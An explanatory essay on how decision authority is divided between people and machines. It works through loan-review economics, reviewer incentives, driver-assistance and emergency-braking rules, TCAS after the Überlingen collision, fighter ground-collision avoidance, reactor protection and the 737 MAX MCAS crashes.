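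Overlap between human and machine errors weakens the case for human authority, however high the stakes are, because it shrinks *m* − *h* on the cases where the machine is likely to be wrong. The remedy is a reviewer who uses different information, such as a loan officer who visits the bakery and may learn something new, since an officer who reads the same credit file may repeat the software's mistake.

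### When an action can't be undone

An irreversible action can do harm if it is a mistake, and it also removes the chance to act on later information. Economists call the value of keeping that chance quasi-option value. The OECD attributes the idea to work published in 1974 by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. Quasi-option value applies when the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible and waiting would allow someone to learn more.

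Let *r* be the value of waiting, and suppose that the machine would act at once while a referral would cause a useful delay. The rule becomes

*m* − *h* > (*c* − *r*)/*s*

If a review costs 5 euros, a mistake costs 10,000 euros and *r* is 50 euros, the threshold falls from 2.05 to 1.55 per cent. The bank should then refer some cases to a reviewer who errs more often than the machine. The earlier conclusion still holds, because the gain comes from the delay. If the software could wait for the same information on its own, the bank should let it wait and save the 5 euros. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to give people more authority only if they can use the time better than the machine can and waiting does not itself do irreversible harm.

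Most learning algorithms try actions and improve from their mistakes, which doesn't work when a single mistake is irreparable. Even a small risk accumulates. A machine that takes a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe at each step has only about a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps safely. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

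A machine can come close to its mentor's average performance while asking for help less and less often, provided that what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* for a machine that asks for help in unfamiliar situations. Their result supports giving people a good deal of authority early on and less later. However, the guarantee is relative to the mentor, so a machine with a reckless mentor may learn to be reckless.

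### When the reviewer stops trying

So far we have treated *h* as fixed for a given reviewer, but it also depends on the reviewer's effort, which depends on who has authority. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) study this in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* by adapting Aghion and Tirole's model of a boss and a subordinate. In their version, the AI works on the boss's behalf and the subordinate is a human worker.

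As before, *B* is the value to the employer of its best option, and *α* is the fraction of it that the worker's favourite brings. The AI succeeds with probability *E* at no effort, and the worker with probability *e* at an effort cost of *g*(*e*). The worker gets *b* from their own favourite and *βb* from the employer's. Either side can now have authority, and accepts the other's proposal only if it has found nothing itself. The employer's expected payoffs are:

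- worker has authority: *e*·*α*·*B* + (1 − *e*)·*E*·*B*
- AI has authority: *E*·*B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·*α*·*B*

When the AI has authority, the worker's knowledge matters only if the AI has found nothing, so the worker adds effort until *g*′(*e*) equals (1 − *E*)*b*. A worker with authority keeps going until *g*′(*e*) equals (1 − *Eβ*)*b*. Workers therefore try harder when they have authority, and Athey and colleagues describe those under AI authority as tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". A better AI makes workers try less under either arrangement.

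If *E* is at least as large as *α*, the AI should have authority. Otherwise it should have authority only when

(1 − *E*)/(1 − *E*/*α*) ≥ *e*(worker has authority)/*e*(AI has authority)

The employer's stake, *B*, does not appear in this test because it multiplies both payoffs equally. Take *α* = 0.9, *β* = 0.5, *b* = 1 and an effort cost of *e*²/2, with an AI that succeeds half the time. The worker's effort is 0.75 with authority and 0.5 without it, which gives the employer 0.8*B* and 0.725*B* respectively. The worker should therefore have authority whether *B* is a thousand euros or a million. If the AI succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the employer gets 0.900*B* when the worker has authority and 0.909*B* when the AI has it, so the AI should have authority whatever the stakes. Once the price of a review is negligible, the referral rule doesn't depend on the stakes either, only on whether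 the human or the AI errs less.

In this example the employer would have received 0.9*B* without AI, because the worker would have made a full effort. Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer might sensibly choose a less reliable AI, or even one whose proposals the worker dislikes, to keep the worker alert. This result is theoretical, and choosing an AI for those reasons would be odd in surgery. The model also leaves out disasters, since nobody in it picks a harmful option by mistake.

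A reviewer's effort depends on what the reviewer personally stands to gain or lose, which may have little to do with the stakes of the decision. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who may accept a machine's advice despite being more accurate than the machine, because disagreeing takes effort. People give up less accuracy in this way as their own reward for being right and penalty for being wrong increase. A bank officer on a fixed salary has the same reason to check a 500,000-euro mortgage as a 500-euro overdraft, unless the bank adds a stronger incentive to check the mortgage.

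Paying reviewers for accuracy is an obvious fix, but it gets more expensive as machines improve. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, which Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes for managers. Suppose a proper check takes effort that the reviewer values at 1 euro, and always finds any error. If the machine errs once in 100 cases, a check raises the chance of a correct result by one percentage point, so the bank must pay 100 euros per correct result to make checking worthwhile. If the machine errs once in 1,000 cases, the bank must pay 1,000 euros. Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that no payment scheme based only on observed accuracy avoids this rise in payments, although elaborate schemes may slow it.

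Suppose the cost of a review rises as the machine's errors become rarer. At 100 euros per review and a 1 per cent error rate, checking pays only if a mistake costs more than 10,000 euros. If the error rate falls to 0.1 per cent and the cost of a review rises to 1,000 euros, the threshold becomes a million euros, so a tenfold drop in errors raises the stakes needed to justify human review a hundredfold.

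Yin and colleagues propose planting cases in which the machine's answer is deliberately wrong and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If one case in twenty is a plant and the bonus is 20 euros, a diligent reviewer earns an average of 1 euro per case, however rarely the machine makes real mistakes. Ignoring the cost of preparing the plants, checking is then worth the money when a mistake costs more than about 100 euros at a 1 per cent error rate, or 1,000 euros at 0.1 per cent. The plants have to resemble the machine's real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to recognise them and check the other cases less carefully. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing errors that people have caught before.

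## How do drivers and cars share control, from route advice to emergency braking?

The referral rule depends on the person having time to look at the case. A bank can hold a loan application for a day, but a car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres every second, so even the right answer from a driver can come too late. Drivers and cars therefore divide authority in several ways at once. Satellite navigation proposes a route, speed assistance warns the driver or stiffens the pedal, lane keeping pushes on the steering wheel, and emergency braking stops the car without waiting for the driver.

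Goodrich and Boer (2003), in *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, sort driver-assistance systems by who starts them. A driver switches on cruise control to reduce their workload, whereas a collision-avoidance system starts itself. They also distinguish suggesting a change from forcing one, and both the driver and the system can do either. A warning light suggests that the driver slow down, while automatic braking forces the car to slow. The driver can suggest a new speed to the cruise control with a button, or force it off by pressing the brake.

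### Advice about the route

With satellite navigation, the driver sets the destination, the software proposes a route and the driver steers. Ignoring an instruction delays the driver by a few minutes at most. But a driver in an unfamiliar town knows almost nothing about the alternatives, and so resembles the uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, who accepts whatever the subordinate proposes. Accepting the route is usually sensible, but it becomes dangerous when the map omits a hazard, such as a low bridge or a track that is impassable in winter.

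In 2017, Allen Lin, Brent Hecht and two co-authors published a collection of news reports of 158 serious incidents involving navigation devices. Missing or wrong map data about road surfaces and bridge clearances contributed to some of them. The collection shows how people come to harm but not how often, because newspapers don't report uneventful trips. It also leaves out any crashes that navigation devices prevented because drivers didn't have to read a map while driving.

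An instruction to turn left sounds the same whether it leads to a city street or a desert track. The stakes are much higher on the desert track, but the driver gets no signal to check that turn more carefully.

### A pedal that pushes back

Intelligent speed assistance compares the car's speed with the legal limit, which it gets from a digital map, a camera that reads road signs, or both. The European Union has required it in new models since July 2022 and in every new car since July 2024. Carmakers can choose a warning sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back against the foot, or automatic speed control.

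Whichever they choose, the driver must be able to exceed the limit and to switch the system off, although it comes back on each time the car starts. European law thus leaves drivers able to speed, even though other laws forbid it. One reason for this is that the system can get the limit wrong, for example when its camera reads a sign meant for a side road. Another is that a driver may occasionally need to accelerate out of danger.

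Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control* ("haptic" means working through touch), describe a related pedal they built to help drivers keep their distance from the car in front. The pedal gets stiffer as the gap closes. It can only hold the car back, because it never presses itself down. If it were too stiff for the driver to press, neither the driver nor the machine could accelerate.

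British trials suggest that drivers tend to override a speed limiter on the roads where it is most needed. Frank Lai and Oliver Carsten analysed these trials, in which 79 people drove cars with an overridable limiter between 2004 and 2006. The limiter cut extreme speeding and made speeds more uniform, but the drivers who stood to gain most in safety overrode it the most.

Carsten and Fergus Tate had earlier estimated that if every British car had a speed limiter that drivers could not override, there would be 20 per cent fewer injury accidents and 37 per cent fewer fatal ones. They calculated these figures from the relation between speed and accidents, and assumed that the limiter always has the right speed limit. Even so, the estimates suggest that letting drivers override the limiter results in substantial harm, some of it to people outside the car.

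### Two ways to share a steering wheel

Steering is harder to share than speed because the machine can push in either direction. In blended control, the car's steering command is a weighted sum of two inputs:

*θ* = (1 − *w*)·*d* + *w*·*m*

Here *d* is the angle the driver chooses, *m* is the angle the machine sets, and *w* is the machine's weight, between 0 and 1. Suppose the driver turns 10 degrees to avoid a pothole while the machine, which has not detected it, steers straight ahead. If *w* is 0.7, the car steers only 3 degrees. To get the full 10, the driver would have to turn the wheel about 33 degrees.

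In haptic shared control, both parties push on the same wheel, and the car goes where the wheel points. The machine applies a torque in proportion to the gap between its target angle and the actual one:

*T* = *K*·(*m* − *θ*)

*K* is the stiffness of an imaginary spring that pulls the wheel towards the machine's target. If *K* is 0.2 newton-metres per degree, a driver who holds the wheel 10 degrees away from the target feels a pull of 2 newton-metres, which is easy to resist. At 2 newton-metres per degree, the pull is 20 newton-metres, far more than ordinary power steering requires. Under haptic control, a driver who holds the wheel there gets the full 10 degrees at either stiffness, whereas blended control gives the driver's command only partial weight.

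Abbink and colleagues prefer the haptic version. They argue that when a machine adds its input separately, it is unclear what the machine is contributing, so the person has difficulty working out when and how to disagree. The vehicle also responds differently from one moment to the next, which may erode the person's feel for it.

They call the stiffness the "level of haptic authority". At zero, the driver steers alone. If the spring is too stiff for anyone to overpower, the car steers itself, and the driver may only be able to switch the system off. The designer can choose any level in between, and if the torque stays below what a person can exert, the driver can always overpower the system.

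*K* is hard to choose because a stiff spring keeps the car in its lane better when the machine is right, but makes the machine's mistakes harder to correct. In an experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie that Abbink and colleagues review, guidance improved lane following by at least 30 per cent and reduced the visual demand on drivers by about 29 per cent. But when the experimenters put objects in the middle of the lane, on the path the machine was following, drivers with guidance hit more of them than drivers without it, even though the spring was deliberately weak.

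For ordinary lane keeping, Abbink's group at Delft University of Technology stiffened the spring-like force that guides the steering wheel as the car drifted towards the edge of the lane, which gave the machine more authority as the risk grew. Drivers stayed in lane better and steered less, though some still resisted the wheel's force.

For an obstacle that appears suddenly in the road, they instead lowered the steering wheel's stiffness around the angle that led straight into the obstacle. In the most urgent cases, they made the stiffness negative, so the wheel tended to swing away from that angle and the driver had to apply force to keep steering toward the obstacle. The driver chose left or right, and the system then helped steer quickly along the chosen path. In a simulator, this reduced crashes and cut response times by at least 100 milliseconds compared with unaided driving.

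So in the same emergency, the car took more control over whether to swerve, while the driver still chose the direction. This is a good division if the driver has seen whether a pedestrian is on the pavement and the car's sensors have not detected this. Better sensors would weaken the argument for leaving the direction to the driver.

Most of this evidence comes from short simulator sessions that compared guidance with unaided driving. Abbink and colleagues concede that researchers had hardly tested whether people come to depend on the guidance or lose their skill over months of use. Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues (2018) note in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control* that designers usually keep the steering wheel's stiffness constant.

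### From the simulator to the road

PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) is one of the largest studies of these systems in ordinary use. PARTS is a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its researchers matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states.

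Cars with newer equipment may also have more careful drivers or cover fewer miles, so comparing crash counts alone would mislead. The researchers instead compared the number of each type of crash with the number of crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. These crashes serve as a control because the car's own lane keeping or braking should have little effect on them. If equipped cars have fewer crashes of the relevant type per control crash than unequipped cars, the equipment is probably the reason.

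| System | Type of crash | Estimated reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane departure warning only | One car leaves the road | 2% | −1 to 5% |
| Warning and lane keeping | One car leaves the road | 5% | 3 to 8% |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | One car leaves the road | 4% | 1 to 8% |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | Car hits a pedestrian or other non-motorist | 9% | 3 to 14% |
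| Emergency braking | Car hits the rear of another vehicle | 49% | 48 to 50% |

How many crashes a system prevents depends on both its authority over the car and how soon it detects what is ahead. A warning alone had no detectable effect, a push on the wheel had a small one, and automatic braking halved the crashes it was meant to prevent. Pedestrian braking has the same authority over the brakes but cut the crashes it targets by only 9 per cent. A pedestrian is smaller than a car and may step out at the last moment, so the system may detect the pedestrian too late to brake.

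The pedestrian estimate also depends heavily on statistical adjustment. Equipped cars had 4,168 crashes with non-motorists and 290,485 control crashes, while unequipped cars had 12,883 and 660,072. These raw counts imply a reduction of about 26 per cent, but most of that disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the vehicles, the drivers and the conditions in which they crashed.

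The effect of lane keeping is also harder to measure because the study recorded which systems a car had when it left the factory, but not whether they were on at the time of the crash. Drivers who found the wheel's nudges irritating may have turned lane keeping off, which would lower the measured effect. A separate NHTSA study of fatal crashes from 2016 to 2022 estimated that lane keeping reduced fatal road departures by 24 per cent, but the confidence interval runs from 2 to 42 per cent, so the true effect might be large or very small.

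### Braking without being asked

Suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h towards a stationary lorry on a dry road. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 31 metres to stop, which it would cover in 1.4 seconds at its original speed. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react must therefore notice the danger at least 2.9 seconds before impact. A driver who notices it between 2.9 and 1.4 seconds before impact can't stop in time, but automatic braking can still prevent the crash.

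This is why emergency braking can leave the driver in charge for so long. At 1.4 seconds, the machine only has to do better than a driver who has not yet braked and no longer has time to, so the human error rate in the referral rule is close to 100 per cent. Waiting also avoids unnecessary braking, since many apparent collisions never happen because the vehicle ahead turns off or the driver steers around it.

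The benefit of automatic emergency braking has persisted across several analyses. In the models PARTS studied, the reduction in rear-end crashes rose from 46 per cent in the oldest to 52 per cent in the newest. According to NHTSA's summary of the group's later work, *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, the reduction is 55 per cent for rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries and close to 60 per cent in newer models. The systems are less effective in heavy vehicles and at preventing crashes with motorcycles, buses and large trucks.

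Automatic emergency braking sometimes activates when there is no hazard. In 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of unexpected braking. Complaints are a poor guide to how often this happens, because most drivers who experience it never report it to a regulator, and some who do may have missed a real hazard. In November 2026 the agency was still asking the public for data on false activations and the risks they create.

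False braking could also distort the estimates of the benefit. If a car stops for no reason, the driver behind may hit it, and the PARTS method would count that as a control crash. Extra control crashes would make the equipped cars look safer than they are. NHTSA reports a check that used each vehicle's mileage instead of control crashes. It gave a 50 per cent reduction, and the usual method gave 48 per cent. If false braking had added many control crashes, the usual method should have given the higher figure, so the distortion is probably small. The check doesn't measure how many people false braking injures.

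### Who may switch it off

The United States has decided that drivers should not be able to turn off automatic emergency braking. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, requires every new car and light truck to brake automatically for vehicles ahead at up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph. In track tests, the car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and must also avoid a pedestrian dummy, in some tests in the dark.

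*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, published in the eCFR, the government's online code, forbids a control that disables automatic emergency braking, with a few exceptions. Police vehicles may have one. The system may also turn off when the driver selects a mode that interferes with it, such as towing, but it must normally turn back on when the car next starts. To check for false alarms, testers drive the car over a steel plate like those that cover holes in roadworks. The car fails if the system adds at least 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity) to the driver's own braking.

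Although the standard bans an off-switch, its requirements do not address whether a firm press on the accelerator or a sharp turn of the wheel should cancel the braking, so carmakers can decide that for themselves. A driver may therefore be able to override a particular intervention but not switch the system off in advance. That makes some sense, because a driver can see the road when overriding one intervention, but would have to guess at the whole day's conditions when switching the system off in the morning.

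Carmakers asked for a switch to turn off automatic emergency braking. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) lists the situations they cited, including parades, racetracks, support cars in cycle races, and a roof-mounted kayak that overhangs the windscreen. The agency replied that a well-designed system would detect the kayak and turn itself off, and that a car built for public roads has to meet the standard even if its owner also races it.

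Volkswagen offered evidence from Europe, where the corresponding United Nations rule permits a switch to turn off automatic emergency braking. The data covered more than 30,000 cars and over 12 million trips. Drivers turned the system off more than ten times in only 0.2 per cent of cars (about 60), and on fewer than 0.005 per cent of trips (about 600). Volkswagen concluded that a switch does little harm. NHTSA was unpersuaded because American roads and driving habits differ from Europe's.

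If hardly anyone uses the switch, allowing it leads to few deaths, but forbidding it also inconveniences few people, so the numbers can support either side. It would help to know who the 60 were. If they were driving support cars in cycle races, they were using the switch as intended, but the British speed trials give some reason to suspect that the people keenest to turn a safety system off are those who need it most.

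The deadline for complying with the American rule is now uncertain. Carmakers challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). On 24 November 2026 the government proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that 2025 models still struggle to avoid contact at high speed and in poor light. The 2029 deadline remains in force until the agency adopts the change.

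*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a campaign group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". The group finds the delay odd because the same department is speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking. The two sides disagree about how well automatic braking must perform and by when, but neither proposes that the car should wait for the driver's approval before it brakes.

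### When the car hands back control

Emergency braking takes authority from the driver for a second or two. When cars steer and brake for long stretches, the problem is how to give authority back. The engineering society SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car can bring itself to safety if nobody responds.

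A Level 3 car hands control to the driver when it reaches the limits of what its designers prepared it for, such as roadworks with confusing lane markings or a failing sensor. Under the referral rule, this counts as referring its hardest cases to a person. But the driver may have been reading email and not seen how the situation developed, and has only seconds to decide.

Drivers vary widely in how long they need to take over from the car. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over at 70 mph when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and the slowest would have travelled about 800 metres before taking control. The typical driver needed about four and a half seconds when watching the road and about six when reading.

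In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies and found that drivers took back control faster in urgent situations, and more slowly when they had a phone or tablet in their hands. But faster responses can be worse ones. In a simulator study by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers who had five seconds' warning of an obstacle decided sooner than drivers who had seven, and generally made worse manoeuvres. Drivers have only begun to regain control when they put their hands on the wheel, so a takeover time measured at that moment understates how long they need.

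The United Nations rule for Level 3 lane-keeping systems allows for some of this. In a planned handover, the car must keep driving after it signals, and it may begin to slow down and stop only if the driver hasn't responded after at least ten seconds. That would be enough time for most of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers but not the slowest. Because the car must handle the stop if the driver fails to respond, the rule doesn't rely on the driver as the last safeguard.

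At Level 2 the car may give no signal, because the driver is supposed to notice the problem unaided. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S was running on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, as it approached a junction in Key Largo, Florida, where the road ended. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. The car went straight through the junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and badly injuring her boyfriend.

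In the lawsuit that followed, *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla blamed the driver, who had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator. The dead woman's family and the injured man argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. The driver had testified that he expected the car to brake for an obstacle, so he had not decided to overrule the car, even though pressing the pedal was technically an override.

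## Why do machines hold the authority in some of the gravest emergencies?

Emergency braking takes over when the driver has run out of time, and engineers apply the same reasoning to emergencies that threaten hundreds of people. A person can deal with a danger only if

*available time* > *time to notice* + *time to judge* + *time to act*

In some emergencies a person has too little time to respond, so the human error rate, *h*, is close to 100 per cent, however skilled the person is. Suppose the machine's error rate is 2 per cent and a mistake causes harm *s*. Leaving the decision to the person causes about 0.98*s* more harm on average, so the case for the machine grows with the stakes. High stakes also justify the expense and false alarms of an automatic takeover, which nobody would accept just to avoid a missed turning.

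### An order that outranks the controller

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which works independently of ground equipment. It first announces "traffic, traffic" to prepare the pilots. If the danger persists, it issues a "resolution advisory", such as "climb, climb". When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

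The pilots still fly the manoeuvre, but the machine detects the danger and chooses the response. Usually, software proposes an action and a person chooses. According to ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, these orders usually come 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest. Training guidance calls for pilots to respond within five seconds, which leaves time to move the controls but very little to discuss the order with an air traffic controller.

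On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing cargo jet with two were flying at the same altitude over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, describes the sequence of events.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
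|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller tells the Tupolev again to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide near Überlingen, killing all 71 people |

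The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. On the Tupolev, a copilot with no assigned duties on that flight pointed out the TCAS order to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The controller's colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines, and the controller was also handling a delayed Airbus at another workstation. He gave his first instruction at least a minute too late to keep the aircraft properly separated, and he did not know about the contradictory TCAS order.

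MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes the investigators' conclusion that there would have been no collision if both crews had obeyed TCAS. But the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by impact, so the aircraft would probably also have missed each other if the Boeing had ignored TCAS and stayed level. Either TCAS or the controller alone could have prevented the accident, which happened because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller.

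The rules had not settled whether pilots should follow TCAS or air traffic control when the two conflicted. One ICAO text required pilots to avoid manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS order, while another preserved their "best judgement and full authority". The Tupolev's manual prohibited opposite manoeuvres but also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. ICAO had circulated training guidance in 1997 that told pilots to follow TCAS in a conflict, but this guidance carried less weight than a rule.

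Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended making obedience to TCAS compulsory. ICAO approved amended procedures for use from 2003. They require pilots to follow a TCAS order even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre opposite to it. The procedures make an exception if following the order would endanger the aircraft. They also give warnings about stalling, wind shear and nearby ground precedence over TCAS.

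Some fixed order is needed, and there are good reasons to put TCAS above the controller. According to advice to pilots reported by FlightGlobal, a controller's radar updates more slowly and is less accurate than TCAS. In Zurich, the radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, and in that time these two aircraft came more than 4 kilometres closer.

TCAS has formal authority, but ICAO notes that some pilots ignore its orders or do the opposite. Some Airbus airliners can now fly the manoeuvre TCAS orders automatically. A newer system called ACAS Xa could also help. In simulations that ICAO cites, it cut near-collisions by about 20 per cent and reduced unnecessary alerts.

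### A fighter jet that takes over at the last moment

Tight turns in a fighter can drain blood from a pilot's brain, and a pilot who faints cannot follow any order. A conscious pilot may become disoriented or focus so hard on a target that they don't notice the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

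Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student who fainted during a turn of more than 8 g. His jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet while his instructor could only shout "recover" over the radio. Auto GCAS took over with less than four seconds left. The student told the Edwards AFB news service that he was confused for "one second" after waking and then started to pull up, but by then the aircraft was already recovering.

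Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that this was inadequate because false alarms reduced trust, a disoriented pilot could misread the warning or make the wrong manoeuvre, and an unconscious pilot could not respond.

The designers of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter jets from hitting the ground, ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, avoid interfering with the mission, and prevent collisions. Fighters often fly close to the ground on purpose, so a system that pulled up whenever the ground was near would disrupt far more flights than it saved. Pilots can also switch Auto GCAS off, and would probably do so if it kept interrupting them.

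The designers therefore had to find out how late a takeover must be for pilots to accept it. Test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up at the limit of their comfort and rated their anxiety. The machine has to act between the moment when pilots would accept a takeover and the last moment when the aircraft could still clear the ground. Lyons and colleagues call this interval the "nuisance budget".

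Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, argues that time is a better measure than distance because it accounts for the aircraft's speed and dive angle. A height of 400 metres is comfortable in level flight, but a jet descending at 250 metres per second would hit the ground from that height in 1.6 seconds. In Skoog's test plan, crews first practised with at least four seconds to spare, then reduced the margin in steps to no less than 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if they became uncomfortable.

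Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The US Air Force had predicted that it would save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary gave the same figures as the company when announcing that Israel's F-16s would receive the system. Aviation Week reported in 2026 that the US Navy would begin installing it too.

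The count of rescues comes from the maker, but the individual cases are persuasive, especially those in which the pilot was unconscious. The system's effect on how other pilots fly is less clear. Lyons and colleagues warn that some may take more risks because they expect it to save them. The display could add to the temptation because it shows two arrows that move toward each other as a takeover approaches, so pilots can see how much lower they can go.

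### Half an hour without an operator

Nuclear power stations also let machines respond first, though the people there are awake and may have several minutes to act. A reactor's protection system uses several separate sensors to measure quantities such as power, pressure and temperature. If enough of the readings cross a limit, often two out of four, the system inserts control rods that stop the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel still gives off heat, so other automatic systems have to keep it cool.

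*Early initiation of safety systems*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), says inspectors should expect safety systems to keep a plant within safe limits for approximately 30 minutes after protection is first needed, "without the need to claim operator action". To "claim" an action means to rely on it in the argument that the plant is safe. Operators may still act during that half-hour, but the design shouldn't depend on it. A US standard summarised by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, uses measured response times to help determine which safety actions operators may perform and which must be automatic.

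Most of the thirty minutes allows for judgement, since an operator facing many alarms has to work out which fault caused them. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators misread the situation and reduced the flow within minutes, before they had enough time to reach the correct diagnosis, and part of the core melted.

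Nuclear reactor operators can shut the reactor down by hand at any time, but they cannot keep it running when the protection system requires a shutdown. Letting either the operators or the system stop the reactor makes sense because an unnecessary stop does little harm. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor stands idle for a day and electricity sells for 50 euros per megawatt-hour, the lost output is worth 1.2 million euros, a tiny fraction of the cost of a meltdown.

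### How far a pilot may go

Computers on airliners also limit what pilots can do before an emergency develops. Since the A320 entered service in 1988, Airbus's computer-controlled airliners have normally prevented pilots from stalling the aircraft or exceeding set limits on bank and structural load. With the wing flaps retracted, pulling the control stick all the way back produces at most 2.5 g. Boeing's 777, introduced in 1995, instead makes the controls harder to move as the aircraft nears a stall or banks too steeply, but the pilot can overcome the resistance with more force.

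Under Airbus's approach, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull back fully on the stick without worrying about a stall, while Boeing's lets a pilot damage the aircraft if that is the only way to save it. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines 747 pulled about 5 g to recover from a dive over the Pacific, which bent the wings, but they landed safely. A hard limit of 2.5 g might have prevented that recovery, but limits on bank angle might have kept the aircraft out of the dive.

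Hard limits also depend on good data. In 2008 a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent false readings of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight computers twice pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. The following year, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the stall protection switched off, as they are designed to do when the computers lack reliable data. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people aboard died. Leaving authority with a machine whose data are bad can cause harm, but returning it to the crew can give them control when they least understand what is happening.

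### Authority based on one bad reading

Boeing's 737 MAX had engines that were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

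In October 2018 that sensor gave a false high reading on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The aircraft was not close to stalling, but MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain raised it more than 20 times, but the software could start again after each correction. The plane crashed, killing 189 people. In March 2019 another false reading contributed to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which killed 157.

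Pilots could disable MCAS by using two switches to cut power to the motor that moved the tail. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and assumed in its safety analysis that crews would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. The company therefore relied on rapid human judgement, which reactor designers avoid doing. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to adjust the tail by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

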